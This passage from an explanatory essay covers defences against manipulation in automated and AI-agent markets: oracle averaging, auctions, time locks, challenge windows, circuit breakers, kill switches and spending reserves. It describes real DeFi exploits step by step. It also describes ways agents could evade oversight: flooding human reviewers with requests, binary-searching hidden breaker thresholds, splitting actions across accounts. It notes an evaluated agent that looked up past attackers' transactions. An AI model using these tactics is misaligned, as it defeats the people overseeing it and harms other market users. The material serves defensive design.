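The attacker never repays the loan, so it loses tokens worth $10,000 but keeps $20,000. Both contracts do what their designers specified. The attacker does not even need $10,000 to start, because some contracts offer flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction.

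AI agents have been better at recognising such plans than at carrying them out. In a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, an agent using GPT-5.4 appeared to succeed in 10 of 20 past cases of price manipulation, but it had looked up the real attackers' transactions. Once the researchers blocked this, it succeeded in 2, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*. Written guidance raised its success rate to 70%, but the researchers had based that guidance on the same 20 cases.

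The best-known human case involved Mango Markets, an exchange and lender on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to sell himself a large number of futures on Mango's own token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges Mango used to price the token, and the price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. The account that had bought the futures now showed a profit, and Mango let him withdraw about $110 million of other customers' money against it. The price then collapsed. He later returned about $67 million under a settlement that Mango's token holders approved.

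Eisenberg described what he had done as "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". In April 2024, a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but the judge threw out all three convictions in May 2025. He ruled that prosecutors had brought the two commodities charges in the wrong district and had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement to Mango, whose program lent money automatically. The ruling on the district left open whether the trades were illegal manipulation, more than two and a half years after Eisenberg made them, so a designer should not count on the courts to supply a rule that the program lacks.

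### Averaging the price over time

The usual technical defence is to use the average price over a period instead of the latest price. If the lender averages the pool's price over the past 30 minutes, with a block every 12 seconds, the average covers 150 blocks. Pushing the price from $100 to $400 for one block raises that average only to $102.

To raise the average to $400 within one block, the attacker would have to push the pool's price to $45,100 by paying about $202,000 for 95 tokens worth $9,500. The price has to stay there until the next block, which gives other traders a chance to sell tokens into the pool at the inflated price. If they do, the attacker loses about $193,000 to gain $10,000 from the lender.

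This protection also delays the lender's response to real price changes. Suppose bad news cuts the token's true value from $100 to $30. After three minutes, the average is still $93, and anyone can borrow $46.50 against a token worth $30. Borrowing remains profitable until the average falls to $60, which takes 17 minutes. An agent needs only seconds, so the lender has the same problem as the trading firm with a stale offer. Halving the averaging period halves the 17 minutes but also cuts the cost of the attack from $193,000 to $131,000.

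The lender can avoid much of this trade-off by lending against the lower of the current price and the average. A sudden rise then has little effect, while a fall counts at once. However, if the lender also uses this price to decide when to sell borrowers' tokens, somebody could push it down to force a sale and buy the tokens cheaply. The lender can also keep its total loans against each token below the cost of moving that token's price. This matters most for thinly traded tokens like MNGO.

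### A bidder with a side bet

The proof for the second-price auction assumes that a bidder cares only about getting the hour and what it pays. Suppose the $60 bidder has made a bet with an outsider that pays it $1 for every dollar of the final price. If it knows the highest bid is $90, it should bid $89, because it still loses the auction but the bet pays $89 instead of $60.

It has a reason to overbid even if it cannot see the other bids. Suppose it faces one honest rival whose value is equally likely to be anything up to $100, and the bet pays *s* dollars per dollar of the price. Raising its bid *b* by $1 has two effects:

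- With probability (100 − *b*)/100, the rival still wins and pays $1 more, so the bet pays another *s*.
- With probability 1/100, the bidder now wins at a price of about *b* where it would have lost, and gains *v* − *b*.

The best bid is the one at which these effects cancel out, which gives

*b* = (*v* + 100*s*) / (1 + *s*).

With *s* = 1, the $60 bidder should bid $80. The $90 bidder then pays $80 instead of $60. If the rival's value had been $70, the $60 bidder would have won the hour even though the rival valued it more. With *s* = 0.01, the best bid is $60.40, so a small side bet does little harm.

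A bet on a low price can give the top bidder a reason to stay out of the auction. If the $90 bidder holds a bet that pays $2 for every dollar the price falls below $60, bidding honestly wins it the hour at $60, a gain of $30, and the bet pays nothing. If it stays out, the $60 bidder wins at $40 and the bet pays $40.

Outside bets led banks to manipulate LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from the banks' own reports of their borrowing costs. Traders whose contracts were tied to the rate asked colleagues to report higher or lower figures. The calculation discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the reports, but this did not prevent the manipulation.

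An auctioneer cannot easily see outside bets, because a smart contract on any blockchain could settle them using the published price. Futures exchanges limit the size of traders' positions partly to discourage manipulation, but a limit on one exchange does not cover bets placed elsewhere or spread by one owner over many names.

### Running two sound mechanisms together

The outside interest may also be a second auction. Suppose two sellers hold second-price auctions at the same time, each for one hour of computing time. A bidder needs only one hour, which is worth $90 to it. If it bids $90 in both auctions and the highest rival bid in each is $60, it wins both, pays $120 and loses $30.

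No other pair of bids is always best either:

1. If the highest rival bids are $60 in the first auction and $200 in the second, the bidder should win the first, so its bid there must exceed $60.
2. If they are $200 and $60, its bid in the second auction must exceed $60 for the same reason.
3. But if they are $60 and $60, these two bids win both hours and lose $30, when winning only one would have gained $30.

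Each auction is strategy-proof on its own, but the pair is not. The proof for one auction assumes that the value of its hour is fixed, whereas here an hour is worth $90 or nothing depending on the other auction. Speed also becomes valuable again. If one auction closes a tenth of a second before the other, an agent has time to read the first result and then decide whether to bid in the second, but a person does not.

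Running two strategy-proof mechanisms together is safe if a participant's total gain is the sum of its gains from each, and if its report in one cannot affect what others report in the other. For example, if two sellers each auction an hour of computing time, a bidder that values each hour at $90 whether or not it gets the other, and can afford both, should bid $90 in each auction. When these conditions fail, the sellers can make honest bidding the best strategy again by merging their auctions into one Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, where a bidder could state that it wants only one hour. But the sellers would have to cooperate, and they could hardly include every other market in which the bidder might buy computing time.

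### What a usable guarantee must state

A claim that a mechanism is safe from manipulation is useful only if it comes with its assumptions, in a form specific enough for somebody to check. For an auction of computing time with sealed bids, they might look like this:

| Subject | Example of an assumption |
|---|---|
| Participants' aims | No bidder gains or loses more than one cent elsewhere per dollar of the price. |
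| Number and identity | There are at most ten bidders, and each has a different owner. |
| Computing power | Nobody can break the encryption before the deadline. |
| Share of honest parties | Fewer than 67 of the 100 committee members who hold the decryption key would open bids early, and at least 67 will open them on time. |
| Trusted inputs | The clock that sets the deadline is accurate to 10 milliseconds. |

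Aims are the hardest of these to check, especially when the bidders are language models. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that standard truthful auctions fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on the prompt. If an agent values the hour at $90 under one wording and $70 under another, whoever states the guarantee has to specify which counts as the agent's true value.

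Some safeguards, such as the fines that stop an operator from hiding fake bids, depend on the number of bidders. The list of trusted inputs should include any attestation from a protected processor, because cheap physical attacks can forge one.

The guarantee should also include what happens if an assumption is slightly wrong. In the example with one rival, a side bet of one cent per dollar changes a bidder's best bid by less than $1, and doubling the bet roughly doubles the change. But secrecy can fail all at once when a 67th committee member joins the collusion.

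## Giving slow overseers time to act

When an assumption behind a guarantee turns out to be false, people can still limit the damage if they have time to act. The users of Beanstalk, an Ethereum program that issued a digital dollar, had no time to respond. Anyone who deposited money in Beanstalk received votes on changes to it. Voting normally took days, but a two-thirds majority could immediately carry out any proposal that was at least a day old.

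On Saturday 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. On Easter Sunday, the attacker did the following in a single transaction:

1. Borrow about $1 billion through flash loans.
2. Deposit the money in Beanstalk and receive more than two thirds of the votes.
3. Vote for the proposal and execute it.
4. Repay the loans and keep about $76 million.

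Beanstalk lost about $182 million in all, partly because its currency collapsed. Its users had a day to read the proposal, but nothing suggested it could pass, because its author had hardly any votes until the last moment.

Suppose Beanstalk had required a two-day wait between the vote and its execution, with voters' deposits locked until then. A flash loan cannot last that long, so the attacker would have needed an ordinary loan. Lenders on the blockchain require collateral worth more than the loan, so the attacker would have needed over $1 billion in assets to borrow $1 billion. The interest for two days, at 10% a year, would have been only about $550,000.

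If voters could withdraw their deposits right after voting, the flash loan would still have worked. The delay would then have helped only if someone had used the two days to cancel the proposal or get their money out.

Designers use several devices to fit a human decision into an automated system:

| Device | What triggers it | What stops | Who decides | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time lock | Any use of a listed power | That action, for a fixed time | Whoever may cancel it | Disguise the action |
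| Challenge window | Every claimed result | Payments that rely on the claim | A watcher, then a program or arbiter | Bribe or block the watchers |
| Circuit breaker | A measure crosses a threshold | Trading in one asset or a whole market | A program | Trade ahead of it, or set it off on purpose |
| Spending cap | A total reaches its limit | Further spending | A program, with people granting exceptions | Split the spending among accounts |
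| Kill switch | Somebody sees a danger | An agent, a firm or a market | The holder of the switch | Provoke its use against a rival |

### Time locks

A time lock is a smart contract that holds a power, such as the power to change another program, and enforces a delay before anyone can use that power. Someone with enough votes or keys queues an action, and the contract publishes it. During the delay, often two days or more, a guardian can cancel the action and users who dislike it can leave. If the action isn't cancelled, anyone can execute it after the delay.

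A time lock treats silence as consent, so an attacker can succeed by making a harmful action look dull. In May 2023, an attacker persuaded the voters of Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of payments, to approve a proposal that supposedly followed the logic of an earlier one. Its code could delete itself, which let the attacker put different code at the same address after the vote. The new code gave the attacker about 1.2 million votes, more than all the other voters had. Voters had time to object, but the system later ran different code from the code they were shown. A time lock therefore has to record the exact code, for example by storing its hash, and check that it is unchanged before running it.

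Time locks also delay repairs. In September 2021, a faulty upgrade caused Compound, a lending program, to give some users far too many of its tokens. Every correction had to go through a process that took about seven days. Tokens worth around $80 million were exposed at first, and while the repair was pending, someone triggered the release of nearly $70 million more. Attackers can also read the public queue to learn which flaw the developers are about to fix.

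The usual compromise is to make the program quick to stop but slow to change. A few guardians can pause it immediately, but they cannot move anyone's money, and the pause ends after a week unless the voters extend it. Without the time limit, the guardians could demand payment to end the pause.

### Challenge windows and the people who watch

Arbitrum and similar networks report the results of their transactions to Ethereum, which does not repeat the work. It accepts a result if nobody successfully disputes it within a challenge window of about a week:

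1. The operator posts the result of a batch of transactions together with a bond.
2. Anyone who recalculates the batch and gets a different result can post a bond and dispute it.
3. The operator states the result halfway through the calculation, and the challenger says whether the error comes before or after that point. They keep halving the disputed part. A calculation of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds.
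4. Ethereum carries out the one step that remains in dispute, and the party that got it wrong loses its bond.

One honest watcher is enough to defeat a false result, however many others support it, provided that the watcher checks the batch, can afford the bond and gets its messages through. This is a much weaker requirement than the honest majority that a committee needs.

However, somebody has to pay the watcher. Suppose checking a claim costs $1 and catching a false one earns $10,000. Checking pays only if more than one claim in 10,000 is false. If the watcher always checks, the operator will not cheat, so the watcher loses $1 every time and has a reason to stop, which would make cheating profitable again.

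In general, let *w* be the cost of checking, *R* the reward, *G* the gain from undetected fraud and *B* the bond. The two sides are in equilibrium when the operator cheats with probability *w*/*R* and the watcher checks with probability *G*/(*G* + *B*). With *G* and *B* both at $1 million, the watcher checks half the claims and one claim in 20,000 is a fraud that succeeds, for an average loss of $50 per claim. The loss occurs because nobody has a reason to spend $1 to check each claim.

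Raising the bond to $3 million without changing the reward increases the average loss to $75, because the watcher then has to check only a quarter of the claims to deter the operator, and more frauds get through. With a $1 million bond and a $500,000 reward, the average loss falls to $1. Adding watchers may not help, because each has less reason to check if another is likely to find the fraud first.

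The proposed design for Truebit, a system for outsourcing calculations, includes planted errors. If checking a claim costs $1, and one claim in 1,000 contains a planted error that earns its finder $2,000, each check brings in $2 on average even if real fraud never happens. Watchers must not be able to tell which errors are planted.

A cheat can also challenge itself. If it sees an honest challenge waiting in the mempool, it can front-run that challenge under another name and collect the $500,000 reward from its own $1 million bond. It then loses only half the bond, and the honest watcher gets nothing. The contract should therefore destroy part of every forfeited bond, and challengers should commit to their challenges before revealing them.

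### Keeping the challenge out

A correct challenge has no effect if it arrives after the window closes. In 2018, the Ethereum game Fomo3D offered a jackpot to the last person to buy a ticket before a clock ran out, and each purchase added time to the clock. One player bought a ticket and then filled the following blocks with expensive transactions for about three minutes, so nobody else could buy one before the clock ran out. The player won about $3 million.

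This would cost much more today. Ethereum's base fee rises by 12.5% after each full block, so ten minutes of full blocks would multiply it by about 360, and 20 minutes by about 130,000.

An attacker could instead bribe block producers to leave the challenge out. If 90% of them accept and each block's producer is chosen at random, the probability that the challenge stays out is 7% for five minutes and 0.5% for ten. An hour would be ample if the bribed producers only left the challenge out of their own blocks. But a large majority can also refuse to build on any block that contains it. A week gives people time to notice this and organise a response outside the system.

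False challenges can hold up honest results too. Requiring challengers to post a bond makes this expensive, but a rich attacker could still pay for a series of disputes unless the contract limits their total length.

### How long the delay has to be

For an action that has to wait, the delay must exceed the oversight lag, which has three parts:

delay > detection + deliberation + execution

Suppose three of five people have to agree before they can cancel a suspicious transfer.

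| Step | Weekday | Holiday weekend |
|---|---|---|
| A program raises the alarm and a person sees it | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Three of the five people agree to cancel | 4 hours | 30 hours |
| They sign, and the blockchain records the cancellation | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Total | 5 hours | 41 hours |

A 24-hour delay looks generous on a weekday, but an agent can wait for Easter. A 48-hour delay leaves seven hours to spare.

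*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a similar condition for an agent whose behaviour drifts. The average detection time plus the reaction time must be shorter than the time the agent takes to leave its safe limits. An average may be enough for accidents, but an attacker will pick the moment when detection is slowest.

Some actions happen too fast for a person to notice, assess, escalate and act. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder moved from one computer to another in 27 seconds. Delaying an agent's actions helps only if someone is monitoring the agent, and the paper also cites a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their governance of AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of them.

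An agent can also defeat a delay by submitting more requests than reviewers can read. If each review takes half an hour and an agent queues 200 requests, a single reviewer needs 100 hours to read them all. If requests are approved by default after 48 hours, most will go through unread. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate human reviewers. The queue therefore needs a limit, and requests beyond it should wait or fail instead of passing by default.

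For actions that take effect immediately, the designer has to cap what an agent can spend during the oversight lag. If the owner can bear a loss of $100,000 and the lag is 41 hours, the cap is about $2,440 an hour. If the designer instead sets a daily cap of 24 times that amount, $58,560, an agent that starts just before midnight can use three daily caps within 41 hours and spend over $175,000. The program should therefore cap total spending over any 41-hour period. It should also count all of one owner's accounts together, because otherwise an owner with ten accounts would have ten caps.

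### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 that afternoon, an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the American regulators' report on the crash, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

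At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. Five seconds is too short for people to decide much, so the pause probably worked by giving other programs time to submit buy orders.

The circuit breaker for the whole market required a 10% fall, and the Dow Jones index fell by a little over 9%, so it did not trigger. Individual shares had no such rule. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at one cent a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) puts the temporary loss in the value of American shares at roughly $1 trillion.

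American regulators first introduced pauses for individual shares and then, from 2013, price bands. For most large companies, trades must stay within 5% of the average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The breaker for the whole market now halts trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 7% and again after 13%, and closes the market for the day after 20%.

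A pause in one security can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, the new bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders price a fund by looking at the shares it holds, so they found it hard to value funds when those shares were not trading.

### Rushing towards a halt, or causing one

If a market closes whenever prices fall 5%, and they have already fallen 4%, anyone who needs cash today has a reason to sell now. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to attract the price.

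In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on the first day. On the fourth day, the fall reached 7% about two minutes after the first halt ended, and regulators suspended the rule that night. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) models how the prospect of a halt can lower prices and make them more likely to reach the threshold.

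Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A study of price limits in Taiwan found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak signs of this at the lower limit. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. American shares hit the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and other firms found no significant rush to trade beforehand. Traders may have less reason to rush when a halt is short and the next threshold is far away. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and the second one stopped trading until the next day.

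Somebody may also cause a halt on purpose. Suppose that a 10% price fall in the liquidity pool from earlier, which holds 100 tokens and $10,000, closes a nearby computing market for a day. A competitor can cause that fall by selling 5.41 tokens for $513. The tokens were worth $541, so the competitor loses at most $28 plus fees, while the closure might cost the market $10,000 in sales. Taking the price from several exchanges, or requiring the fall to last, makes the attack more expensive. The 15 seconds in the American rule give other traders a chance to reverse an artificial move.

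Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger conditions so that participants' agents cannot game them. But a hidden trigger, like any secret safeguard, deters nobody, and agents can search for a hidden threshold. If it lies between one and 1,000 orders a second, an agent can find it in about ten tests by halving the range each time, and can use a fresh account for each test. Choosing a new random threshold every day means that what the agent learns is out of date the next day.

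### Delays and breakers for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several levels for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in the number of transactions, one group of agents taking over a resource, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The mildest responses raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular agents. The strongest response pauses all non-essential activity. A halt automatically triggers an analysis of the anomaly, and full operation resumes once the overseers have classified it and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal does not specify the thresholds, and evidence from stock markets suggests that they matter a great deal.

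They also suggest a very small tax on each interaction between agents, though they acknowledge that it has drawbacks. At a tenth of a cent per message, a person who sends 100 messages a day pays ten cents, while an agent that sends 1,000 a second pays $86,400 a day. The tax discourages mass probing and spam, but it does not stop a trick that earns a cent each time.

In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues propose compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, and clearance periods during which people can cancel a deal. They describe a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000 on servers. During the negotiation, its owner notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the corrected limit. With a clearance period, the owner could still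 cancel the deal.

Compulsory delays can enlarge the swings in markets where many agents react to the same signal, although Reid and colleagues expect delays to calm these markets. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents notice that an insurer has cut its price. If they switch one after another, the insurer may raise its price after the first 200, and the rest will stay where they are. If they all have to decide now and switch in an hour, all 1,000 may commit before the price changes. Letting agents withdraw at the end of the delay would reduce this problem, but it would also give them a free option, like the one bidders have when they can refuse to reveal a bid.

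### Charging each action against a reserve

A cap on the number of actions does not account for how harmful each one is. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes charging an agent a toll for each action with outside effects, based on how much riskier the action is than a fixed safe alternative, such as doing nothing. If what remains of a reserve covers the toll, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system replaces it with the safe alternative or asks a person.

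Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, a single-author preprint, examines how the agent's operator might avoid the toll. Suppose the toll on a total exposure of *E* dollars is *E*²/1,000,000, so that $1,000 costs $1 and $10,000 costs $100. Chen considers five attacks:

- **Splitting an action.** The operator makes ten payments of $1,000 instead of one of $10,000. This fails if each toll is the increase in the charge on the running total. The ten tolls are then $1, $3, $5 and so on up to $19, which add up to $100.
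- **Choosing the safe alternative late.** After seeing the toll, the operator names a risky alternative, which makes the action look harmless by comparison. The contract prevents this by fixing the alternative in advance.
- **Using several accounts.** Ten accounts that spend $1,000 each pay $10 in total. The contract has to charge everything under common control as one account.
- **Sending broken requests.** A request that the system cannot read never reaches the toll gate, so an unreliable model can look safe. In one set of tests, about 36% of requests from the model Kimi K2.5 were invalid. Chen's remedy is to send such failures to a person and charge a fee at least as large as the average toll.
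- **Naming the wrong model.** The operator insures a reliable model and runs a less reliable one. Chen proposes a schedule of penalties under which naming the true model is always at least as good as lying.

The proof for the third attack assumes that the operator cannot use proxies or related companies to escape the common account. Preventing this is the hardest part in practice, as the work on false-name bidding shows. The fourth attack matters less than it seems. In Chen's model, an operator gains from failing on purpose only if the toll exceeds the value of the action plus the cost of the failure, and it would then usually do better not to attempt the action.

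*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulation to compare such a reserve with a circuit breaker. Fifty purchasing agents may each spend up to $50,000 per order, and their owner can tolerate a loss of $250,000. When a supplier's price suddenly jumps, many of the agents decide to buy at once.

| Control | Average loss, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| Limits on each agent only | 2.4 |
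| Breaker that sees losses instantly | 1.03 |
| Breaker that sees losses 50 steps late | 2.2 |
| Shared budget, charged before each order | about 0.48 |

The rush to buy lasts 50 steps, so a breaker that receives loss data 50 steps late has almost no effect. The shared budget never exceeded the limit in 300 runs, because the program sets aside 52% of an order's value before the order goes out. In the simulation, only one order in 20 loses more than that share. The accounting takes a few millionths of a second on a single computer.

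The budget let through all the routine orders before the rush but only 14% of those during it, and some of the refused orders would presumably have been useful. The protection depends on correct charges. If the program classifies a final payment as refundable, or if many losses it treated as independent happen together, the real loss can exceed the budget.

### Stopping an agent altogether

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, losing the firm over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the American securities regulator, an internal system had sent 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. A kill switch would have let them stop trading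 before looking for the cause.

EU rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. The Bank of England is considering whether AI agents call for broader controls. In the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, deputy governor Breeden (2026) said simulations could be used to explore whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is experimenting with such simulations with the Bundesbank and the innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements. Breeden also called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every agent action.

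The Bank of England also runs a consortium of outside experts, whose views are not Bank policy. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record concerns that agents may act too fast for existing kill switches and circuit breakers, and that switching off one system could block payments across the financial system. According to the June minutes, a working group noted that trouble could spread between firms within minutes of an outage at a shared provider. One member wanted kill switches for agents that influence the behaviour of many consumers.

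A kill switch can also leave a task half done. If an agent sells shares in New York and the switch stops it before it buys the matching futures in Chicago, its owner keeps a risk that the second trade would have removed. The switch needs a safe stopping procedure, such as cancelling open orders but completing matched pairs of trades. A kill switch also cannot undo what the agent has already done. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents whose actions are irreversible.

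### What the delays cost

Holding $1 million for a one-week challenge window costs about $960 in lost interest at 5% a year. Some firms pay users of networks like Arbitrum within minutes, for a fee, and wait out the window themselves. These firms lose their own money if the result is false, so they have a reason to check it, which adds watchers.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that while an action is under review, the agent suspend only the steps that depend on it. If a person has to approve a flight, for example, the agent can keep comparing restaurants but must wait to book a hotel for those dates. Once the flight is approved, the agent has to check prices and availability again.

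Competition makes delays harder to keep. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Exchanges that slow trading can lose business in the same way. During the 2010 crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares, but other exchanges carried on. The price bands introduced afterward apply to all American exchanges, so traders cannot avoid them by switching exchanges, but no authority can impose such a rule on every blockchain.

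A market without that protection can keep more of its users by delaying only large transfers. With the cap of $2,440 an hour and the 48-hour delay from the earlier example, an agent that makes 1,000 payments of $2 every hour never has to wait.
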